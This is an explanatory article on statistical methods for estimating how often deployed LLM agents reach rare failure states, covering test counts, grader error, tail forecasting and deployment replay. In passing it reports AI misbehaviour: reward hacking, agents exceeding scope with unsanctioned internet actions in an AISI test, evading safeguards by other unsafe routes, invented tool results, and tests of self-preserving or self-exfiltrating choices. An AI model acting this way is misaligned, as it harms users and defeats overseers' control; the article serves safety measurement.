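# Estimating how often deployed LLM agents reach rare failure states

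## What it means for an agent to reach a failure state

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, often a call to a tool such as a file system, web browser or email account, and reads the result before choosing again. Most executions end with the task finished or abandoned. Very occasionally, one ends in what its operators would call a failure, because the agent has deleted a database, emailed private records to a stranger or made an irreversible payment. Estimating how often this happens is a problem in rare-event statistics, a field applied earlier to finance and manufacturing. The problem is unusually hard for agents because failures may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, and the sequences of actions and results that could lead to them are too many to list. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal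 and colleagues (2026) argue that safe deployment depends on how often such events might occur, not only on whether they can.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that works on the user's own machine. The program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each query contains all the earlier ones, so the prompt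 keeps growing, and when it passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues.

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as K steps. At step k the model receives a context C<sub>k</sub>, generates a response G<sub>k</sub> and gets back a result R<sub>k</sub> from the environment. The run's trace records every context, response and result in order. It includes the results because they influence everything the model generates afterwards.

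The trace can still mislead about what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Harm can also go unreported, as when an agent emails an outsider and doesn't mention it in its closing message.

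### Exact states and control states

An agent's exact state is the full text of its history together with the current condition of every file, account and service its tools can touch. What the agent does next can depend on any of this. Two runs rarely share an exact state for long. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and that small early differences grow into different ways of solving the problem. There are far too many exact states to estimate a separate probability for each.

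A control state is a label that keeps only what matters for safety, such as "has read private data". *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It treats a run as a sequence of exact states, called configurations, with an observation and an action between each one and the next. An abstraction function assigns every configuration to one of a finite set of abstract states, so a run of fifty thousand words becomes a short path through a few labels. A failure state is a control state that counts as the failure in question, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the path ever enters it.

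The labels omit some information. Suppose one agent opens a payroll file because its user wants a payroll summary, and another opens the same file because a malicious web page told it to. Both get the label "has read private data", though the second is surely more likely to mail the file out. This is a problem for anyone who computes with the intermediate labels, but not for a tester who only counts failures, since counting needs only the label for the failure itself.

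### The failure probability

The failure probability is the chance that a single run, drawn from a stated mix of tasks, reaches the failure state. Yang and colleagues give the definition for one fixed input x. A function Φ reads the whole output y and returns 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so the probability for that input is the average of Φ over everything the model might generate:

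$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[\Phi(y)]$$

A deployment has many inputs. If task x makes up a share w(x) of them, the failure probability of the deployment is

$$p = \sum_x w(x)\,\mu(x).$$

The rate at which an agent reaches a failure state depends on the mix of tasks, the horizon, the environment with its safeguards, and the rule for what counts as a failure, so it has no definite value until someone specifies all four.

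The mix of tasks supplies the weights w(x). An agent that fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks involving customer records, and never on anything else, fails once in 100,000 runs if such tasks are 1% of its work. In a test suite made up entirely of such tasks, it fails once in 1,000 runs. Each rate is correct for its own mix of tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that tests before release generally use prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are good for stress-testing but poor for estimating frequencies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs for some queries appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, and concluded that an estimate for a single query is a poor proxy for deployment. Where no record of real traffic exists, a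 researcher has to build a distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do so with a second language model, which makes the distribution over prompts explicit and reproducible. Their probabilities apply to a real product only as far as its users' prompts resemble that distribution.

The horizon is the number of steps within which a failure counts. Lengthening it cannot lower the probability of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities for unwanted actions because it was persistent, and that limited internal use revealed failures that existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

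The environment includes the tools, the accounts behind them and any filter or monitor that can stop an action. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", their term for a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between their test environment and production.

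Safeguards also change the rate, but it is hard to tell from the literature by how much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a household agent for which runtime monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. That figure is per action, and a run contains many actions. In another study in the review, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with tools. In most settings, though, the agents finished under 5% of their tasks without an error or a safety violation, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Both results are narrow, and most of the field's principal claims receive the review's lowest grade of certainty.

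The last component is the rule that a grader (a program, a person or another model) applies to decide whether a run contains the failure. Graders can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the user better. The rule must also specify which runs count in the denominator. In one condition of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), 76.8% of runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal. The harmful-action rate was 59.0% among those runs and 45% among all runs. Runs that crash or time out pose the same problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that a ranking computed over completed runs can depend on which runs complete, and estimates of rare failures that occur only in long runs are especially sensitive to this.

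### Where the chance comes from

Even with all four matters settled, the outcome of the next run is uncertain because it depends on which task the agent gets, what the model samples, and how tools and users respond.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question up to 64 times to measure how much of the variation lies between tasks and how much between repeated attempts at the same task. For GPT-4o with web search, on the hardest level of GAIA (a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools), differences between questions accounted for only about 30% of the variance, and the rest arose between attempts at the same question. For GPT-5, differences between questions accounted for 63%. These figures concern ordinary success and failure at answering. The variance for a rare and harmful event could divide quite differently, for example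 if the event occurred almost entirely in a few unusual tasks.

The model's own randomness comes from drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls the spread. Developers cannot switch this randomness off, even by setting temperature to 0, where the model should always pick the likeliest token and so repeat itself exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 traces of coding agents, and in some configurations at temperature 0, the success rate of a full benchmark run had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. The causes include floating-point arithmetic and the batching of requests on servers.

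Tools contribute delays, rate limits and unstable answers. Users are harder to model, because someone trying to make the agent fail will adapt to it, and no fixed probability describes that. If every response from the environment has a probability, Koohestani and colleagues' abstract model is a Markov chain, which the next example defines. If some responses are open choices, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and the natural question is how high those choices could make the failure probability.

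### An office agent with a known failure probability

The true failure probability of a real agent is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a method for estimating it works. An invented agent avoids this problem because its true failure probability can be known. The agent here handles office tasks such as reading files and mail and drafting replies, and it fails when private data reaches someone outside the organisation. It has five control states, and every run begins in the Working state.

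| Present state | Stays put | Moves closer to failure | Goes to Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | to Has private data, 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Has private data | 0.90 | to Draft to outsider, 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Draft to outsider | 0.90 | to Sent (failure), 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Sent (failure) | 1 | none | none |
| Done | 1 | none | none |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. An agent in the "Has private data" state has the same 0.001 chance of starting a draft to an outsider whether it read the file one step ago or forty. "Sent" and "Done" are absorbing states, so a run that enters one never leaves it. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives the standard definition of an absorbing chain, which has at least one absorbing state and a path from every state to an absorbing one in finitely many steps. The remaining states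 are transient. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models LLM agents in the same way, with transient states for intermediate behaviour and two absorbing states for success and failure. Its chain summarizes observable traces and is not meant to recover every hidden state of the agent or its environment.

Staying put only delays a run, so it drops out of the calculation. Let a be the chance that an agent in Working ever reaches Has private data. At the next step it either stays, with the same chance a still ahead of it, or moves there directly:

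$$a = 0.90\,a + 0.01, \qquad a = \frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.1.$$

The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.001/0.10 = 0.01 for moving from "Has private data" to "Draft to outsider", and 0.01 again for moving from there to "Sent". The only route to failure passes through every stage, so the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

That figure assumes no limit on the number of steps. The agent spends ten steps on average in each transient state it visits, so an average run lasts about eleven steps, while a run that fails passes through three states and lasts about thirty. To fail within a step limit, the agent must make three departures before the limit, each with a chance of 0.10 per step. With a limit of 10 steps, the failure probability is about 0.07 in 100,000, so a tester who stopped every run there would report a rate about fourteen times too low. The probability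 rises to 0.59 in 100,000 with a limit of 30 steps and almost 1 in 100,000 with a limit of 100.

### From one run to a deployment

The expected number of failures is the failure probability p times the number of runs N. If the office agent performs a million runs a day, its operators should expect ten failures a day. This holds even when runs influence one another.

The chance of seeing at least one failure is a different quantity, and its usual formula assumes independent runs:

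$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

In 100,000 runs of the office agent, the expected number of failures is one. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of none. In practice, runs share instructions, tools and sometimes attackers, so failures may come in clusters. Yang and colleagues point out that if more than a billion people run agents all the time, a failure rate of one in a billion can still produce many failures.

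Developers use such estimates to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and Yang and colleagues add two more uses, directing repairs to where they matter most and allocating human oversight. Developers can also use them to judge a safeguard. For example, a filter that stopped nine in ten of the office agent's emails to outsiders would cut expected failures from ten a day to one. An estimate also provides a threshold for monitoring. If failures are independent and normally average ten a day, twenty or more will occur by chance only about once in 290 days, so a day like that is a reason to look for a change in the agent or its surroundings. Researchers estimate the rate by counting failures in test runs, replaying real deployments, sampling from altered versions of the agent that fail more often, testing a task stage by stage, fitting Markov chains to recorded runs, and model checking,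 in which an algorithm computes a probability or a bound from an explicit model.

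## Counting failures in test runs, and extrapolating from them

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to run the unmodified agent many times, on tasks drawn from the stated mix, and count the runs that fail. Statisticians call this direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo. It works on any agent a tester can run, without access to the model's weights or a list of the agent's states, but it takes a large number of runs when failures are rare.

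### The binomial estimate

If k of n independent runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. The count k follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the estimate has mean p and standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event, what matters is the size of the error compared with p, which is the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

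Since np is the expected number of failures, estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. The office agent fails once in 100,000 runs, so a tester needs about ten million runs to see 100 failures.

| Runs of the office agent | Expected failures | Relative error | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
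| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none |

A tester who saw ten failures in a million runs could be 95% confident that the rate is between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 100,000 runs. That is enough to warn operators that failures will happen every day at a million runs a day, but not to show whether a new prompt has cut them by a third. Ten million runs, or about 110 million steps, would cost a million dollars at ten cents a run.

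The formula does not include the number of states the agent can be in, so two agents with the same failure probability need the same number of runs, even if one has five states and the other has too many to list. The difficulty comes only from how rare the failure is. Eshra and colleagues point out that the number of observations beyond a given severity falls in proportion to the probability of exceeding it, and that OpenAI's replay of deployment conversations loses resolution for the same reason.

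### When no run fails

Most tests of a rare failure end without one. The estimate k/n is then zero and so is its estimated standard error, which is plainly too optimistic. A tester can still ask which failure probabilities are hard to reconcile with a clean result. If the true value is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

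$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To bound the probability at 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 clean runs. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so the tester needs about 460,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the 95% bound is about 4.74/n, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 runs in total.

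Such a test is hard to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 runs will get through 300,000 runs without a failure only one time in twenty, so the office agent would nearly always fail the test. An agent that fails once in a million runs would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to fail only about once in six million runs.

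The bound also depends on the runs being independent draws from the task mix. Suppose an agent can fail on only 1 task in 1,000, and fails in 1% of its runs on such tasks. Its failure probability is again 1 in 100,000. A tester who runs 300 tasks 1,000 times each has 300,000 runs, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 tasks is a dangerous one. In that case the test will show no failures, and the rule of three will give an unjustified bound. Running 300,000 different tasks once each avoids the problem. Repeating tasks is worthwhile when new ones are expensive, but the number of tasks then limits what the test can show more than the number of runs does.

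Test runs without a failure never establish that the failure is impossible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. If heads has any chance at all, it will come up eventually, but no finite series of tails can rule out a very small chance of heads.

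Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered systems such as the flight controls of passenger aircraft, with a target of about one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can observe a failure-free record of the required length. They also gave a Bayesian argument that, for someone with no strong prior opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure imply only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. Anyone who wants high confidence in a long future therefore needs either a much longer failure-free past or good evidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini examined such evidence, including experience with similar systems and models built from the reliability of components, and concluded that it could not make up the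 difference between what testing can show and the target.

With a uniform prior over p, the probability that a run fails, the chance that the next m runs are all clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300,000 clean test runs, a developer with this prior should put the chance that a first day of a million runs will have no failures at 23%.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. For some agents, developers can afford enough runs to establish a bound of 1 in 100,000 per run. A bound of one in a billion requires three billion clean runs of an unchanged agent. Developers often replace models, prompts and tools, and clean runs of an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

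### Stopping early

A tester who fixes the number of runs beforehand wastes runs if the answer becomes clear halfway. Statistical model checking, which uses repeated simulations of a system to infer whether it has some property, has long used tests that can stop early. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) lists the sequential probability ratio test among the field's techniques.

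That test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, decides between two specified rates. Suppose the office agent's tester would accept a failure probability of 1 in a million and reject one of 1 in 100,000, and tolerates about a 5% chance of either mistake. After every run, the tester updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate to their probability under the acceptable one. A failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and a clean run shrinks it by about nine parts in a million. The tester rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

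The sequential test accepts the agent after about 327,000 runs with no failures, and rejects it if two failures occur within the first 184,000. A fixed-size test with similar error rates would need about 630,000 runs, and would accept the agent if at most two of them failed. On average, the sequential test takes about 250,000 runs if the true rate is the unacceptable one (roughly 60% fewer) and 420,000 if it is the acceptable one (a third fewer). It can take longer if the true rate lies between the two. The test only decides whether to accept the agent, and the fraction k/n when it stops is a biased estimate of the failure rate because of the stopping rule.

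Many testers would rather have an interval and watch it narrow as results come in. But repeatedly recomputing an ordinary 95% interval and stopping when it looks good can give a misleading result. For example, a developer might run an agent as unsafe as the office agent 300,000 times, see a failure, rewrite the prompt in a way that changes nothing, and start over. Each attempt has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not that at least one has shown none. In an extreme case described by Kueffner and colleagues, a tester who uses a standard kind of fixed-sample interval and may keep sampling can always find a stopping point at which the interval excludes the true value. They found this mistake in most of the earlier work on statistical model checking of Markov decision processes.

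A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that the stated probability applies to all of them containing the true value at once. The tester can therefore check the results after every run and stop for any reason. Each interval is generally wider than a fixed-sample interval based on the same data.

Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool, which uses confidence sequences along with other improvements, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That comparison used models with many transition probabilities to bound, and the older methods were very conservative. The saving should be much smaller for someone counting one rare failure. If a test passes an agent after n runs without a failure, and an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 must pass no more than 5% of the time, n has to be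 about 300,000, whatever statistical method is used.

Statistical model checking has had little use on LLM agents. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulation of residential segregation in which one resident used a language model and tool calls to decide which neighbours were similar to it. The checking program treated the simulation as a black box and ran it as many times as the requested accuracy required. Adding the language model made the simulation much slower but did not change its behaviour. The study estimated the share of satisfied residents. Satisfaction was a common outcome, so the results do not show how the method performs on rare ones.

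### A count from a real test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, which the institute conducted with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organisations. The institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

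Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15%. This calculation treats the runs as independent draws from one population, which they were not. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for 35. All the unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs belong to Mythos 5. The rate for Mythos 5 is therefore 9 in 43, or 21%, with an interval of about 10 to 36%, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 1 in 35. The other five models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a rate near 7% for the group. The pooled figure of 8.2% is therefore mainly a result of how many runs each model received. Some runs also influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is wider than any of these intervals.

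AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by turning on internet access and turning off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also misled the agent into believing that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. The public cannot use the models in these configurations, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

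The count is also subject to a selection effect, because the institute made it after a security alert had revealed one of these actions, and an evaluation in which nothing happened would not have prompted such a report. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could show how common it is across evaluations. The count is good evidence that the behaviour was common in this setup, but it can't be used to estimate the rate for an ordinary office agent. If such an agent failed once in 100,000 runs, only about one in 800 tests of 122 runs each would show a failure.

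The institute found the ten runs by combining automated scanning of transcripts with expert reading. This was practical with 122 transcripts, but a test with hundreds of thousands of runs has to rely mostly on an automatic grader, so the grader's mistakes become important.

### How grader error limits a count

Suppose the office agent's grader catches every real failure and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 clean runs. In 100,000 runs it will flag about 101, of which one is a real failure. Reporting the flagged fraction as the failure probability would overstate it by a factor of about 100. More test runs would not help, because false alarms would keep the flagged fraction near 1 in 1,000.

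A standard correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers have the same problem in estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. Let s be the chance that the grader flags a true failure and f the chance that it flags a clean run. The flagged fraction q and the failure probability p are then related by

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

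This works well for common events. For rare ones, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in either are large compared with the difference. If the tester measures f by checking 10,000 clean runs and finds 10 false alarms, the standard error of f is about 3 in 10,000, which is 32 times the office agent's failure probability. The corrected estimate may well be negative.

Even a tester who knew f exactly would struggle, because the number of false alarms in 100,000 runs varies by about 10 from one test to the next, too much to detect a single true failure. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about a billion runs, a hundred times as many as with a perfect grader.

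It is better to have people read every flagged run. In 100,000 runs of the office agent, that means about 101 traces, which is manageable. In ten million runs, it means about 10,000 traces, which would take some 840 hours to read at five minutes each. Reading the traces removes false alarms if the readers are reliable, but it can't recover failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the confirmed count will be 10% too low on average, and the tester can correct for this only if they know the grader's catch rate.

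Measuring that figure requires real failures, which are scarce. Testers can plant artificial failures in traces, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. They can also read a random sample of unflagged runs, but only about one in a million of those would contain a missed failure. In practice, a confirmed count is a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true count is unknown.

A grader that checks the outcome can do better than one that judges the trace. For the office agent, a program could read the mail server's log and list every message that left the organisation. Someone would still have to decide whether the contents were private. The false-alarm rate also varies with the kind of task, so a rate measured on a test suite may not hold in deployment.

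### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures treats all clean runs alike, though some came closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be above zero even if the query has produced only safe responses. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely response, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

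Jones and colleagues study how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. The survival function S(ψ) is the fraction of queries scoring above ψ. Their central assumption is that log S is a linear function of ψ for high scores, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. A theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three distributions after suitable rescaling, and one of them is the Gumbel distribution. Suppose that it describes the highest score among m queries. The chance that this highest score stays below x is the chance that all m scores do:

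$$(1 - S(x))^m \approx e^{-m\,S(x)} = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

Here μ and β are the location and scale of the Gumbel distribution. Comparing the exponents and taking logarithms gives

$$\log S(x) = -\frac{x}{\beta} + \frac{\mu}{\beta} - \log m,$$

which is a straight line in x with some slope a = −1/β and intercept b. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), satisfies S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

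$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, then use the fit to estimate Q(n) for a much larger n. They justify choosing the Gumbel over the other two distributions by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of training. This analogy is a heuristic, and the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

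As an invented example, if the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one in a million, the exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds. Extending the line assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The top 1 in 10,000 should then be at about 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 100,000 at about 1 in 470, even though no query in the evaluation set would have looked dangerous.

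### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the corresponding base models. Their Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by several orders of magnitude on average. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts improved with larger evaluation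 sets and generally worsened with longer extrapolations.

The failure probability is an average over all queries, not the risk of the worst one. The study also forecast what it calls aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the target output when the model answers each once. An operator would want this quantity for a deployment. Forecasts from 1,000 evaluation queries, for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In all the experiments, deployment was at most three orders of magnitude larger than evaluation, because the researchers had to generate the larger set to check the forecasts. Extrapolating from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would span six orders of magnitude, twice the largest range tested.

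When the researchers counted any response containing a key term, instead of one fixed answer, they had to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling 100 to 500 responses. The forecasts for the worst query then had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this experiment covered only one model and 10,000 queries. It also excluded any substance for which one of the first 100 queries drew useful instructions at least half the time, because a developer would not need a forecast there.

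They also studied what they call misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts that specialised Claude 3.5 Sonnet for different jobs. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating option. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a choice between two written options may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

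### When the tail does not continue the line

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the highest score in the evaluation set, and that the set contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst scores in deployment. The evaluation set cannot confirm either assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine both in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, and note that the log survival function is not straight for normal, lognormal or Pareto distributions. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the true scores climb faster than the line and the forecast is too low.

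Leaving out a whole kind of query does more damage. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 contains a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and an evaluation set of 250 tasks has none. The ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks and may lie on a perfect line. Extending that line will accurately forecast the worst ordinary task, but it will not forecast the scores of tasks with malicious instructions. A better fitting method cannot fix this if the ordinary scores carry no information about those tasks.

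Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The score was based on the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050, which is only about eight times as large.

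This can be true even though Gumbel-tail forecasts are usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting a line to the top ten scores adds noise that raises forecasts on average, even when the tail is perfectly straight. On the WildChat prompts, the shape of the tail evidently lowered the forecasts by more than the noise raised them. An operator therefore can't rely on the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

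Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail becomes predictable, using the forecast error as the training loss. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training requires scores for task sets as large as the deployment it simulates, so it is most useful to someone who will need many later forecasts from small samples. It can also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer samples from each of their trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks.

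### Agents that take many steps

None of these experiments involved a language model acting through tools over many steps, and as of October 2026 no such test of the method appears to have been published. The nearest experiment is Schwarzer and Niekum's test on a gridworld, where a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning crosses a simulated grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. They scored each layout by the agent's expected regret, meaning how far its result fell short of the best possible. Schwarzer and Niekum believe this was the first use of the forecasting framework outside language-model behaviour. They made layouts with many traps so rare that the evaluation set usually had none, and the untrained forecast was too low as a result.

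One obstacle is obtaining the score, which is the elicitation probability for each task. A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed short answer. An agent can reach the same failure through countless different traces, with tool results in between, so a tester has to estimate the probability by running each task repeatedly. With 500 runs per task, probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million will both nearly always produce zero failures. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to obtain the scores with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this method for single responses and forecasts harm on unseen queries from its estimates for an evaluation set. Other researchers extrapolate from a model's activations, which requires access to its internals.

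Forecasting across tasks is also uninformative for the office agent. Its failure probability is 1 in 100,000 on every task, so there is no variation between tasks to extrapolate from, and whether it fails depends only on chance during the run. A useful score for such an agent would have to measure how close each run came to failing, for example by recording whether the agent opened private data or started a draft to an outsider.

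## Replaying and observing real deployments

A developer who already operates an earlier version of an agent can draw tasks from past user requests, which reflect real use better than a test suite does. Before releasing a new model, the developer can rerun these requests with it and count the failures in its replies. After release, anyone with access to the agent's logs can monitor its work and count the failures they find.

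### How a deployment replay works

OpenAI calls its version of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps for a candidate model X that will replace a deployed model Y:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, which gives a prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
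3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list of tracked categories.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each category, and record the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with X and compare.

r(X → Y) is the simulated rate of a behaviour and r(X) is its rate in production, both per assistant reply. Because the same graders label both sets of replies, their mistakes affect both rates in much the same way. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicts how often the graders will flag the behaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs.

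The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, which the researchers used to check their forecasts for that model. They excluded traffic from Codex, business customers and the API, so the main results concern chat replies, not long agent runs. GPT-5 graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

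For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They later improved their pipeline and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When a production rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). The two methods disagreed in five of these cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure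 rate of zero on the Challenging Prompts, so they predicted no direction. When rates changed by less than 1.5 times, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 and 9 correct out of 14.

The simulation provided little evidence on extremist content. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 flagged replies per 100,000, or one extra in 200,000. It predicted the direction correctly, but the real rate reached 4.6 per 100,000.

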